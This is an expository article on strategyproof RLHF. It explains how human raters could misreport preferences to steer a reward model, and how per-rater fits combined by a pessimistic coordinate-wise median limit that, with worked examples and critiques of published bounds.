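# Pessimistic median rules for learning from human raters who may lie

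## Raters with a stake in the outcome, and the rule in outline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Human raters compare pairs of outputs, a program fits a numerical reward to their choices, and further training pushes the system towards outputs that earn a high reward. Language model developers use RLHF to turn a model that only continues text into one that answers in ways people like. The theory behind the method usually assumes that raters answer sincerely.

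A pessimistic median rule is a version of RLHF for raters who may not answer truthfully. It combines the judgments of several raters so that a rater who wants a particular result gains little by lying. The main proposal comes from *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper that uses tools from the study of voting.

### From comparisons to a policy

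*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the three stages usually used to run RLHF on a language model. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on curated pairs of prompts and responses. They then ask raters which of two responses to a prompt is better, and use the answers to train a reward model, which gives every response a single number. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses get higher numbers, with a penalty that keeps it near its starting point. The result is a policy, a rule that sets how likely each possible response to a prompt is.

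Reinforcement learning needs scores for a great many outputs, and having people score them all would be slow and expensive. As the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, a second language model, called the reward model, learns to predict the raters' choices and supplies the scores in their place. Developers can repeat the cycle with new comparisons of the improved model's outputs.

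Standard practice pools all the comparisons and fits a single shared preference, treating disagreement between raters as noise. This suits raters who have the same taste and sometimes make mistakes, but not raters who want different things. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. Half of the raters assign the outputs A, B and C the rewards 1, 1/2 and 0, while the other half assign them 0, 1/2 and 1. In the pooled data, every output wins half of its comparisons against every other, so a single fitted reward is the same for all three, and training may settle on A or C, which gives half the raters a reward of 0. A developer who recorded who gave which answer could fit two rewards and find that B gives everybody 1/2.

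The example proves a little less than it seems to, because all three outputs have the same average reward, 1/2. B wins only under criteria that depend on how reward is spread among people, such as those Zhong and colleagues use. Still, separate records let the developer choose how to combine the raters, instead of leaving the choice to a side effect of curve fitting.

Raters who disagree and know that their answers shape the result can be tempted to answer strategically, as voters can. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists strategic and ideologically motivated raters, along with inattentive ones, among those a developer should expect. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which raters slant their answers so that a language model repeats narratives they favour. Their results concern what a rater could gain by doing this, not how often it happens.

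Pooling raters' answers does not protect against lying. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), when raters differ in ways the model's inputs don't capture, fitting one reward to their pooled answers amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. A voter under the Borda count can help a favourite by ranking its closest rival last, and a rater can do the same with comparisons. Fitting separate rewards does not solve the problem by itself either. Zhong and colleagues fit one to each party, but they state that their guarantees assume non-strategic feedback. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes paying raters under a scheme that makes honesty the profitable choice. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical and look for a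 training rule that works without them.

### Rewards, choices and welfare

Most of the analysis concerns the simplest case, with one prompt and one response. Each of k raters answers n comparisons. The developer fixes the pairs and collects all the answers before training starts, so raters control only their answers.

The model describes each response, given its prompt, by d numbers called features. One might measure how directly the response answers the question, another how heavily it hedges. Rater i has a reward vector θ_i, which contains the weight that rater gives each of the d features. The rater's reward from a response is the inner product of the two vectors, which is the sum of each feature times its weight. For example, a rater with the vector (2, −1) gets 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8 from a response with the features (0.5, 0.2).

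The developer knows the features and has to learn the weights. Linear reward in known features is a strong assumption, though a common one in RLHF theory. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, point out that it is less restrictive than it appears, because a developer can add features until a weighted sum can represent a complicated taste. Adding features increases d, so the developer has to estimate more weights from the same answers.

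Linearity also means that we can describe a policy by its feature average z, a vector of d numbers obtained by averaging the features of the policy's responses over prompts and over its own randomness. Rater i's utility under the policy is the inner product of θ_i and z, so two policies with the same feature average give every rater the same utility, even if they respond differently to particular prompts.

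The Bradley-Terry-Luce model, a standard formula for noisy choice, connects reward vectors to answers. If two responses are worth r₁ and r₂ to a rater, then

P(the rater picks the first) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

The probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Doubling every entry of a reward vector doubles all the differences and makes the rater's answers more consistent. The answers therefore show both which features a rater likes and how strongly, and a rater who wants to appear to have stronger preferences can do so by answering more consistently.

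Average welfare is the mean of all the raters' utilities under a policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the raters represent the population the system should serve, so the goal is to maximise average welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues support such sums by citing a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi: if a group's preferences obey the usual axioms of expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights or how to put two people's utilities on a common scale. In the average used here, a rater with a longer reward vector counts for more.

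A policy's welfare gap is the best attainable average welfare minus the policy's average welfare. Because utilities are linear, average welfare equals the inner product of z with the mean of the k reward vectors. Maximising it therefore requires only that mean, which any rater can shift.

### What counts as a lie

A training rule is strategyproof if no rater can gain by answering falsely, whatever the others do. Written out, the condition is

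E[utility of i when i answers according to θ_i] ≥ E[utility of i when i answers according to θ′],

for every rater i, every false vector θ′ and every set of answers the other raters might have given. Both sides measure utility with the true θ_i. The expectation E averages over the randomness in rater i's own answers, since even an honest rater sometimes picks the worse response. A rule is ε-strategyproof if it satisfies the same inequality after ε comes off the right-hand side, so that no false vector can gain a rater more than ε.

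Under this definition, a lying rater picks a reward vector other than their own and answers all n comparisons as a sincere person with that vector would, noise included. The definition leaves out a rater who answers honestly and then flips selected labels. Kleine Buening and colleagues exclude that case on purpose, because an honest rater who picks the worse response by chance and then reverses the answer is correcting noise, and they did not want to mix such corrections with manipulation. As a result, the guarantee does not cover gains from patterns of answers that no single reward vector would make likely. The restriction on how a rater can lie applies only to the rater whose incentives are in question, and the other raters may answer in any way.

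Wojtowicz and colleagues study raters who report their reward vectors directly rather than through noisy comparisons. They prove that, in this setting, a rule is strategyproof exactly when it behaves as if it offered each rater a menu of outcomes, fixed entirely by the other raters' reports, and then chose the outcome that the rater's own report ranks highest. A rater has no reason to lie about their preferences, because lying cannot change the menu or get them an outcome they like better.

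### How one rater can steer the result

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that maximising average welfare fails this test, using an example with two raters and two possible responses. Every prompt allows response a, with features (1/2, 1/2), and response b, with features (3/4, 0). Rater 1 has the true reward vector (1, 0) and rater 2 has (0, 1). If the features are directness and caution, rater 1 cares only about directness, rater 2 cares only about caution, and b is more direct than a but has no caution. The example assumes enough comparisons of sufficiently varied responses for the fit to recover whatever reward vector each rater uses to answer.

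| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1's true utility | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Rater 2's true utility | 1/2 | 0 |
| True average welfare | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Average welfare as computed when rater 1 answers by (1, −1) | 1/4 | 3/8 |

If the raters answer honestly, the rule picks a. If rater 1 instead answers as if she disliked caution, reporting the vector (1, −1), response a appears to be worth nothing to her and the rule picks b. Her true utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, rater 2's falls from 1/2 to zero, and average welfare drops by 1/8. In terms of menus, rater 2's report lets rater 1 obtain either a or b, and she prefers b, but an honest report gets her a.

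The lie changes rater 1's answers only slightly. Asked to choose between a and b, she would pick b about 56% of the time if honest and about 68% of the time when lying. Her answers can't be identified as false, because a sincere person with the vector (1, −1) would answer the same way. She could also get b chosen by overstating a preference she really has, without inventing a dislike. Any report of the form (t, 0) with t above 2 is enough. Rater 2 can exaggerate too, and a report of (0, 2) against rater 1's (1, −1) switches the choice back to a. The result then depends on who exaggerates more, and the fitted rewards no longer match either rater's real preferences.

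The weakness is not peculiar to averages. Another rule for raters with diverse tastes, MaxMin-RLHF, chooses the policy that is best for whichever rater fares worst. Kleine Buening and colleagues keep the two responses and rater 1, and give rater 2 the vector (1/2, 1/2). Honest answers again lead to a, which is worth 1/2 to both. If rater 1 answers by (1, −1), she appears to get nothing from a, the rule hurries to her rescue, and it picks b. (If the rule may also mix the two responses at random, it picks b four times in seven, and rater 1 still gains, reaching about 0.64.)

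In the two-rater example, the lie reduces average welfare by a quarter. A second construction shows that one liar among many can destroy nearly all of it. Let B be the maximum length of a reward vector, L the maximum length of a feature vector, and ε a small number. There are three features. Rater 1's true reward vector is (0, 1, 0), so this rater values only the second feature. Each of the other k − 1 raters has the vector (B/(k − 1), 0, 0), so they value only the first feature, and only mildly. Response a has almost the maximum amount of the first feature and none of the others. Response b has ε of the second feature, and the rest of its length is in the third, which nobody values.

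If everyone answers honestly, the rule picks a, which gives rater 1 nothing. So rater 1 answers according to the vector (0, 0, B), as if only the third feature mattered. Because b's third feature is slightly larger than a's first, this one false report outweighs the other raters' combined preferences. The rule picks b, rater 1 gains ε, and the others lose everything. With eleven raters, B and L equal to 1 and ε equal to 0.01, average welfare falls a hundredfold, from about 0.091 to about 0.0009, while rater 1 gains only 0.01. The ratio grows without bound as ε shrinks.

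The phrase "arbitrarily large misalignment with social welfare" in the published abstract of Kleine Buening and colleagues needs some care. Their proposition puts the best attainable welfare at about BL and the loss at nearly as much, but those figures come from summing the raters' utilities in the proof, whereas the paper defines welfare as their average. Under the average, both figures shrink to about BL/k, though the ratio between the honest and manipulated results stays the same.

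The construction also depends on the other raters having such weak preferences. Had each of them held a vector of full length B, three raters would have been enough to defeat the lie, provided the fitting step caps every vector's length at B. With that cap, one liar can in general lower average welfare by at most 4BL/k, because swapping a true vector for a false one changes the summed reward vector by at most 2B in length, and two feature averages lie at most 2L apart. A lone liar in a large group with strong preferences is therefore a modest threat to total welfare. But every other rater has the same incentive to lie, and the bound grows with each additional liar.

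Insisting on exact strategyproofness, however, can greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further conditions, any strategyproof rule will in some cases reach at most 1/k of the best average welfare, where k is the number of raters, and that collecting more comparisons does not help. The proof turns the training rule into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that few voting rules give nobody a reason to vote insincerely. The researchers therefore settle for ε-strategyproofness and add a rectangle condition, which requires that policies can set each feature average to any value in its range, independently of the others. The examples above, with only a and b on offer, violate this condition.

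### The rule in four steps

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a rule called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, which estimates a separate reward vector for each rater and combines the vectors with a median instead of a mean. Each vector is a maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), the one under which that rater's actual answers would have been most probable. With a median, a rater who is already above the middle value for some feature cannot move that value by going higher. Because n answers never determine a vector exactly, the rule also scores each policy pessimistically, by the least favourable reward that the data still allow.

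1. For each rater separately, fit the reward vector that best explains that rater's answers.
2. Around each fitted vector, draw a confidence set, which holds all the vectors that remain plausible given those answers.
3. Pick one vector from every rater's set and take the median of the picks feature by feature; collect the medians that all possible picks produce.
4. Score every policy by its value under the worst of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

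## Fitting one reward vector per rater

Fitting a reward vector to one rater's answers requires a measure of how well any given vector explains them. For comparison j, let x_j be the features of the first response minus the features of the second. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, a rater with the vector θ picks the first response with probability σ(⟨θ, x_j⟩), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) and the angle brackets stand for the inner product. Let y_j be 1 if rater i picked the first response and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of θ adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that θ assigns to the answers the rater really gave:

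ℓ_i(θ) = Σ_j [ y_j log σ(⟨θ, x_j⟩) + (1 − y_j) log σ(−⟨θ, x_j⟩) ].

The maximum likelihood estimate, θ̂_i, is the vector that maximises this sum. The sum has no local maximum that is lower than the global one, so ordinary numerical optimisation finds the estimate.

Suppose a rater makes 200 comparisons between responses that differ by one unit in either directness or caution. In 160 of them the responses differ only in directness, and the rater picks the more direct one 117 times. In the other 40 they differ only in caution, and the rater picks the more cautious one 15 times. The best-fitting weight w on directness satisfies σ(w) = 117/160, so w = log(117/43) = 1.00. In the same way, the best-fitting weight on caution is log(15/25) = −0.51, so θ̂_i = (1.00, −0.51).

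The fit can fail when a rater has made only a few comparisons. If the rater had compared only five pairs along caution, there would be about a one in ten chance that all five answers were identical. No finite weight would then be best, because the likelihood keeps rising as the weight grows. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prevent this by searching only among vectors no longer than B. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave this limit out of their maximisation, but the error bound they borrow from Zhu and colleagues was proved with it, and a working version of the rule needs it.

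### What one rater's answers can move

Suppose three raters each compare 40 pairs of responses that differ only in caution. Two of them pick the cautious response 25 times each. The third prefers bold answers and, if honest, picks the cautious response 15 times. A pooled fit to these answers, with 65 cautious choices out of 120, gives caution a weight of +0.17. If the third rater instead answers according to an extreme reward vector and never picks the cautious response, the count falls to 50 out of 120 and the weight becomes −0.34. One dishonest rater in three is therefore enough to reverse the sign of the weight. When the pairs differ in several features at once, a false answer about caution also shifts the weight on directness, because the fit has to explain every answer by a sum of weights.

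With separate fits, the first two raters keep their weight of +0.51 whatever the third one does. The lie moves only the third rater's vector, from −0.51 to the limit B. It would still distort an average of the three vectors, but the median stays at +0.51 because the two honest vectors are unchanged.

Fitting a separate reward vector to each rater requires more data. If all k raters had the same taste and each gave n answers, pooling would fit one vector to kn answers, whereas each separate fit would use only n. Each rater would therefore have to give k times as many answers for the separate fits to be as accurate as the pooled one.

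### The region around the estimate

How far θ̂_i may be from the vector behind the answers depends on which pairs the rater saw. The matrix

Σ_i = (1/n) Σ_j x_j x_jᵀ

records this. For any direction u of length 1, the number uᵀΣ_i u is the average squared difference between the paired responses along u. The 200 comparisons above give a diagonal matrix with entries 0.8 and 0.2, because four fifths of them tested directness.

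The confidence set contains every θ for which

(θ − θ̂_i)ᵀ Σ_i (θ − θ̂_i) ≤ f², with f of order √((d + log(k/δ))/n).

This is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions that the comparisons cover often and wide in the others. In the example, it extends 1.12f to either side of the estimate along directness and 2.24f along caution. Here δ is the failure probability the developer accepts. Dividing δ among the k raters puts k inside the logarithm and ensures that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every ellipsoid contains the correct vector for its rater.

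For a rater who lies, the correct vector is the one the rater pretended to have. A rater's answers can move the ellipsoid but can't change its shape or size, which depend on the pairs the developer fixed beforehand.

### The constant behind the order notation

The order notation leaves out the curvature of the average log-likelihood, which can matter more than everything the notation keeps. Zhu and colleagues prove the bound by first limiting the slope of this function at the true vector. The slope there isn't exactly zero because answers are random, but with high probability its size is at most about √((d + log(1/δ))/n). The estimate lies where the slope is zero, so its distance from the truth is roughly the slope at the true vector divided by the curvature. A comparison that the rater decides one way with probability p contributes p(1 − p) to the curvature. This is 1/4 for an even choice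 and about 0.01 for a choice the rater makes 99% of the time, because such one-sided answers look almost the same whether the preference is strong or very strong.

The proof replaces every comparison's p(1 − p) with the smallest value it could take, called γ, and the radius f picks up a factor of 1/γ. Both Zhu and colleagues and Kleine Buening and colleagues state it as

γ = 1/(2 + exp(−LB) + exp(LB)),

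with L and B, as before, the maximum lengths of feature and reward vectors. At LB = 1 the factor 1/γ is about 5. At LB = 5 it is about 150, and since the error shrinks only with the square root of n, making up for it takes about 22,600 times as many labels as the bare √((d + log(k/δ))/n) suggests.

Even these figures are too low, because two feature vectors of length L can be 2L apart, so the reward difference between two responses can reach 2LB. The proof by Zhu and colleagues uses 2LB where their lemma has LB. With 2LB, 1/γ is about 9.5 at LB = 1, which multiplies the labels needed by 91. At LB = 5, 1/γ is about 22,000, which multiplies them by nearly 500 million.

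The table below applies this to the worked example, with ten raters, δ = 0.05, L = 1/2 and B = 2 (so LB = 1), and every other constant set to 1. The last row uses ordinary standard errors, which take the curvature from the fitted probabilities instead of the worst case. Each standard error covers only one weight of one rater.

| Width of the region | Weight on directness | Weight on caution |
|---|---|---|
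| Factor 1/γ left out | 0.79 to 1.21 | −0.94 to −0.08 |
| 1/γ = 5.1, as printed | −0.09 to 2.09 | −2.68 to 1.66 |
| 1/γ = 9.5, as the proof requires | −1.03 to 3.03 | −4.58 to 3.56 |
| Ordinary 95% intervals | 0.65 to 1.35 | −1.15 to 0.13 |

The radius without the factor makes the rater's dislike of caution look certain, although the ordinary interval leaves it in doubt. The radius that the theorem supports is too large to establish that the rater likes directness, even though 117 of the 160 choices favored it. Neither radius seems sensible in practice. A developer would probably do better to compute the curvature from the data, though this relies on a large-sample approximation that the published guarantee doesn't cover.

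### Features a rater never compared

If the two responses in every pair shown to a rater are equally cautious, the weight on caution drops out of the likelihood and every value of it fits equally well. Σ_i then has a zero on its diagonal, so it is singular, and the ellipsoid becomes an infinite strip. The same happens less obviously when two features always change together. If the more direct response is always less cautious by the same amount as it is more direct, the answers determine only the difference between the two weights, and a rater with the vector (1, 0) cannot be distinguished from one with (0, −1). Σ_i is also singular whenever a rater gives fewer than d comparisons.

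Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that Σ_i is not singular, and suggest in a footnote adding a small number λ to its diagonal otherwise. This regularisation makes the ellipsoid finite and adds a term λB² inside the square root of the radius:

f = C √( (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB² ), with C a fixed constant.

Regularisation can't supply information about a direction the rater never compared. Along such a direction, the ellipsoid extends f/√λ to each side of the estimate, which is at least CB however small λ is. If C is at least 1 and the estimate is near zero, that interval covers every weight from −B to B. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting λ to (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²n), which shrinks as answers accumulate. This makes the two terms under the root in f equal, so regularisation widens f by a factor of only √2.

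Some gaps in the comparisons are harmless. Zhu and colleagues describe a prompt with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing the responses cannot reveal the weight on the first feature, but the choice between them doesn't depend on that weight. They remove the problem by subtracting a fixed reference vector from all features. A gap in some direction matters when the available policies differ in that direction, and coverage describes how much it matters.

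A developer can avoid most gaps by choosing the pairs carefully. Zhu and colleagues point out that the most informative next pair is the one whose feature difference the earlier pairs covered worst. This calculation uses only the pairs, not the answers, so the developer can plan the whole set in advance and a strategic rater cannot influence the choice.

### Fewer labels through a shared representation

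Zhu and colleagues compute a response's features using a pretrained language model with its last layer removed. This can produce thousands of features, and few raters will answer thousands of comparisons. The usual remedy is to assume that raters' tastes differ in only a few ways.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, let all raters share a map that compresses the d features into m new ones, with m much smaller than d, so each rater has only m weights. Their algorithm fits the map and all the weights together by maximising the sum of the raters' log-likelihoods. If the map is linear, there are dm + km numbers to learn for k raters, instead of kd. With 1,000 original features, 10 new ones and 100 raters, that is 11,000 instead of 100,000. When a rater joins later, the map stays fixed and only that rater's m weights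 have to be fitted.

Their bound on the value a rater loses under a policy trained for that rater has the order

C_i √( m·V/(γ⁴kn) + (m + log(k/δ))/(γ²n) ),

leaving out a regularisation term. C_i measures how well the comparisons cover the target policy, and V measures the size of the family of reward functions, about (dm + km) times a logarithm for a linear map. The first term is the error in the shared map, which all kn answers help to reduce. The second is the error in the rater's own m weights. (Park and colleagues state that two of their constants are equal under the logistic formula, but by their definitions one is the reciprocal of the other, which is why γ appears to the fourth power.)

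The saving in labels is smaller than the count of parameters suggests. Ignoring logarithms, γ and coverage, the bound requires n to grow with m²(d + k)/k + m, while a separate fit requires it to grow with d. In the example, with 100 raters, these values are 1,110 and 1,000, so the guarantee is no better than fitting everyone separately. With 1,000 raters, they are 210 and 1,000. Part of this requirement probably comes from a loose proof. Park and colleagues show that no method can get the loss below the order of √(m/n), and they leave the factor of √m between their two bounds to future work. Because of the lower bound, each rater must give a number of answers proportional to m even if the shared map is perfect.

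The bound also assumes that all raters answer sincerely and that their weight vectors spread over all m directions. Unlike separate fits, a shared map lets a liar influence how other raters' answers are interpreted, because the liar's answers help determine the map.

Suppose three raters compare many pairs along directness and equally many along caution, and the map keeps a single direction (m = 1). Raters 1 and 2 have the vector (1, 0), and rater 3, who dislikes directness, has (−1, 0). If all are honest, the joint fit finds the direction (1, 0) and recovers all three vectors, and the median weight on directness is 1. Now suppose rater 3 answers according to (0, 3), as if only caution mattered. One direction can no longer fit all three raters, and the likelihood is highest at (0, 1), because fitting rater 3's very consistent answers raises it more than fitting the less consistent answers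 of the other two. Raters 1 and 2 don't care about caution, so although their answers haven't changed, their fitted vectors become (0, 0) and the median weight on directness falls to 0.

Five raters with the vector (1, 0) would have outweighed this lie, and a map with two directions could have represented every rater's preferences. The danger is greatest when raters express more distinct preferences than there are shared directions, and when few raters provide information about a given direction.

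Later work extends the idea but still assumes that raters answer sincerely. *LoRe* (2025) builds each user's reward from a small shared set of components, and reports better predictions for users not seen in training than the methods it was compared with. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) learns a shared representation across groups of people, derives an upper bound on the number of answers required, and trains the policy for the group with the lowest average reward, as MaxMin-RLHF does. A liar could therefore influence the policy both by distorting the shared representation and by making their own group appear worst off.

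Kang (2026) claims a much faster rate in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, the most recent analysis. The number of answers needed to bring the expected loss below ε grows only like log(1/ε), compared with about 1/ε² when the loss shrinks like √(1/n). The proof requires every user's best response to beat the runner-up by a fixed margin, so that a roughly correct reward selects the right response. The constant can be very large. For pairwise comparisons with centred rewards no larger than 1, the formula gives about 9 million answers times a logarithm if the relevant wrong reward functions fit the answers worse than the true one by only 0.01 in average log-likelihood. Kang also mentions that the evidence for personalised reward models is mixed, with some studies finding that a single shared model does as well or better.

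Kang's central condition is diversity, meaning that the users' weight vectors must together span every shared direction that could change which response is best. Kang presents this as necessary and sufficient for the fast rate, but the theorem for data collected in advance lists only the margin and some regularity conditions, and the necessity argument concerns learning while in use. Relying on diversity is awkward when raters are strategic, because each direction is identified from the answers of people who care about it. If only one rater claims to care about a direction, that rater alone determines what it means.

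### Grouping similar raters

A developer can instead sort raters into K clusters and fit one vector to each. Park and colleagues assign each rater to the cluster whose vector best explains that rater's answers, and choose the cluster vectors to maximize the total log-likelihood. Their method uses the same shared map, so any distortion in the map carries over. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) tests separate reward models for groups of raters and finds that they match each group's choices better than a common model does. It calls the work preliminary and leaves open whether the gain justifies the extra computation.

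The guarantee for clusters is weaker than the one for individual fits. Park and colleagues bound the average loss per rater by the fourth root of a sum. The terms in that sum that depend on the number of answers, n, shrink at best in proportion to 1/n, so halving the loss can take sixteen times as many answers, compared with four times as many for individual fits. The sum also includes the label discrepancy, which measures how far a rater's answers differ in distribution from those of the rest of the cluster. This term doesn't shrink with more answers, so treating similar people as identical leaves a permanent error.

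Clustering also changes how much influence a liar has. If the median counts each cluster once, a liar whose answers resemble nobody else's may end up alone in a cluster, and with K = 3 would hold one vote in three however many raters there are. Weighting each cluster by its number of members removes that advantage, but a liar who joins a cluster still moves the vector that represents all its members, just as one rater in three changed a pooled weight from +0.17 to −0.34. Park and colleagues propose a defence against strategic raters elsewhere in the same paper, but it doesn't protect the shared or the clustered fit, because it asks raters for probabilities over the possible responses instead of comparisons and charges them costs that make honesty worthwhile.

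## The coordinate-wise median and why one rater cannot steer it

Suppose every rater has answered enough well-chosen comparisons for the fits to be exact, so the developer has the k reward vectors by which the raters answered. Fitting errors would give raters some opportunity to gain by lying, but the argument is easier to follow without them. The coordinate-wise median combines the k vectors into one, a feature at a time. It sorts the raters' weights on directness and keeps the middle one, then does the same for caution and the rest of the d features.

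### Votes on a line

Voting theory gives a reason to expect a median to resist lying. Suppose five people share an office and must agree on a temperature. Their ideals are 18, 19, 21, 22 and 25 degrees, and each of them likes a temperature less the further it is from their ideal. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. The median of the five ideals is 21, so the person who wants 21 has no reason to lie. The person who wants 19 would like the office cooler but can't lower the median by lying, because any report up to 21 leaves it at 21 and any higher report raises it. If the office used the average instead, which is also 21, that person could bring it down to exactly 19 by reporting 9.

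The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) gives the same argument for any odd number of voters and extends it to every other order statistic, such as the lowest reported ideal.

The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that few rules other than the median are strategyproof for single-peaked voters. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) restates his theorem for rules that use only the reported ideals and can produce every point on the scale. Such a rule is strategyproof for these voters exactly when it is a generalized median voter scheme. If the rule also treats all voters alike, it takes the median of the k reports and k − 1 fixed ballots, which the designer chooses before the vote. For odd k, putting half of the fixed ballots at each end of the scale gives the ordinary median, and putting all of them at the bottom gives the lowest report.

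### From the median vector to the policy

Raters care about the policy that the developer computes from the median reward vector, not about the vector itself, and they don't report an ideal point on a line as voters do in Moulin's theorem. The theorem therefore carries over only if the policy responds to the median in a suitable way, which the rectangle condition is meant to ensure.

Under this condition, the feature averages that policies can reach form a box with sides parallel to the axes, in which the average of feature j ranges from l_j to u_j. In the simplest case that Kleine Buening and colleagues consider, every range runs from −1 to 1.

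The best policy for a median vector μ maximises

μ₁z₁ + μ₂z₂ + … + μ_d z_d.

In a box, the developer can maximise each term separately. The best z_j is u_j if μ_j is positive and l_j if μ_j is negative. The size of μ_j does not affect this choice, so the vectors (0.01, −40) and (7, −0.2) lead to the same policy.

With an odd number of raters, the middle weight is positive exactly when more than half of the raters have a positive weight. The whole rule then reduces to a separate majority vote on each feature, for or against having more of it. Here is an example with three raters and three features, each with a range from 0 to 1:

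| | Directness | Caution | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Rater 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −3 |
| Rater 3 | −5 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Median | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Mean | −0.9 | −0.13 | −0.87 |

The median rule produces short responses that are as direct and cautious as possible, whereas maximising the mean would set all three features to zero. Rater 3 detests directness, but the median rule counts this as a single vote against it. Ignoring the strength of preferences makes exaggeration pointless, but it can also lower average welfare.

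As in the office thermostat example, each rater's preference along a feature is single-peaked, and the rule picks the median peak. Here the peak is at one end of the range, because a rater's utility rises steadily towards that end. Other order statistics would also work. With nine raters, a developer who uses the third-smallest weight instead of the median sets a feature high only if at least seven raters want more of it. This is voting by quotas, which *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) lists with median schemes among the classical strategyproof rules. A developer could reasonably want a higher quota for a feature with risky effects, as long as the quota is fixed before anybody answers.

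### Why no single lie helps

The proof takes one rater, i, and lets the other raters report anything at all. Let z be the feature average that results if i reports the true vector θ_i, and z′ the one that results from some lie. Rater i's gain from lying is

θ_i1(z′₁ − z₁) + θ_i2(z′₂ − z₂) + … + θ_id(z′_d − z_d).

Assume that k is odd and no median is exactly zero. It is enough to show that no term in the sum is positive.

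If i has a positive weight on feature j and the honest median is also positive, then z_j is already at the upper end. This is the best possible value for i, so i cannot gain by lying. The same holds if both are negative.

If rater i has a positive weight and the honest median is negative, more than half of the k weights are negative, and the negative ones all belong to other raters. They remain a majority whatever i reports, so the median stays negative, z′_j equals z_j, and the term is zero. The same argument holds with the signs reversed. If i's weight on the feature is zero, the term is also zero.

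So the gain is never positive, and honesty is the best answer whatever the others do. A rater also can't give way on one feature to win on another, because the outcome on each feature depends only on the reports about that feature. (In Kleine Buening and colleagues' version of the second case, a false negative report always makes the median strictly smaller. It can also leave the median where it was: if the others report −3 and −1, the median is −1 both for an honest +1 and for a false −0.5. The conclusion survives.)

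This doesn't contradict the 1/k limit on the welfare of strategyproof rules, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem behind that limit applies only when voters may rank the options in any order. Raters with linear utilities can't rank the points of a box in any order. Of the four corners of a two-feature box, a rater who likes (1, 1) best must like (0, 0) least, and a rater who likes (1, 0) best must like (0, 1) least. The proof of the limit instead gives each response its own feature, so raters can rank the responses in any order.

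The box alone does not stop one rater from steering the outcome. Suppose there is a single feature and three raters whose weights are 1, −0.5 and −0.8. The mean is −0.1, so a developer who maximises average welfare sets the feature low. If the first rater reports 2 instead of 1, the mean rises to 0.23 and the developer sets the feature high. The median is −0.5 in both cases.

### Ties

The proof relies on a majority of "more than half", which may not exist when the number of raters, k, is even. Kleine Buening and colleagues don't require k to be odd. The usual median of an even number of values is the mean of the middle two, so a rater who gives one of those values can shift the result by exaggerating, as with an average.

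If a feature ranges from −1 to 1 and two raters give it weights of 0.1 and −0.5, the median is −0.2 and the feature goes to −1. If the first rater instead reports 1, the median becomes 0.25, the feature goes to 1, and that rater's utility rises from −0.1 to 0.1. More comparisons don't shrink this gain, since the example already assumes exact vectors. The published guarantee is therefore false for even k when the median averages the two middle values.

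The problem persists in larger groups. If two raters with weights −2 and 3 join, the middle values are still −0.5 and 0.1, so the same lie works. In a tied vote, the usual median favours the side whose mildest member has the stronger preference, so each side's mildest member has a strong incentive to exaggerate. If each rater is equally likely to be on either side, independently of the others, a given feature is tied about 25% of the time with ten raters and 8% of the time with a hundred. With a hundred raters and ten unrelated features, the chance of at least one tie is about 56%.

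The developer can easily fix this by recruiting an odd number of raters, or by deciding in advance always to use the lower of the two middle values, or always the upper. The decision must not depend on the reports. The lower value is positive only if at least k/2 + 1 raters have positive weights, so using it sends every tied feature to its lower end. Using the lower value is the same as adding one of Moulin's fixed ballots at the bottom of the scale.

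A median of exactly zero causes a different kind of tie, even with odd k. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) gives the example of three voters with the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0). If these are reward vectors, the rule scores every policy equally. If each feature ranges from 0 to 1 and ties go to the lower end, every rater gets 0, although a policy with the feature average (1, 1, 1) would give each of them 1. The majority vote breaks down whenever most raters are indifferent to a feature and a few care about it a lot. Fitted weights are hardly ever exactly zero, so in practice the indifferent raters would vote up or down by chance, and they could easily outvote the raters who care.

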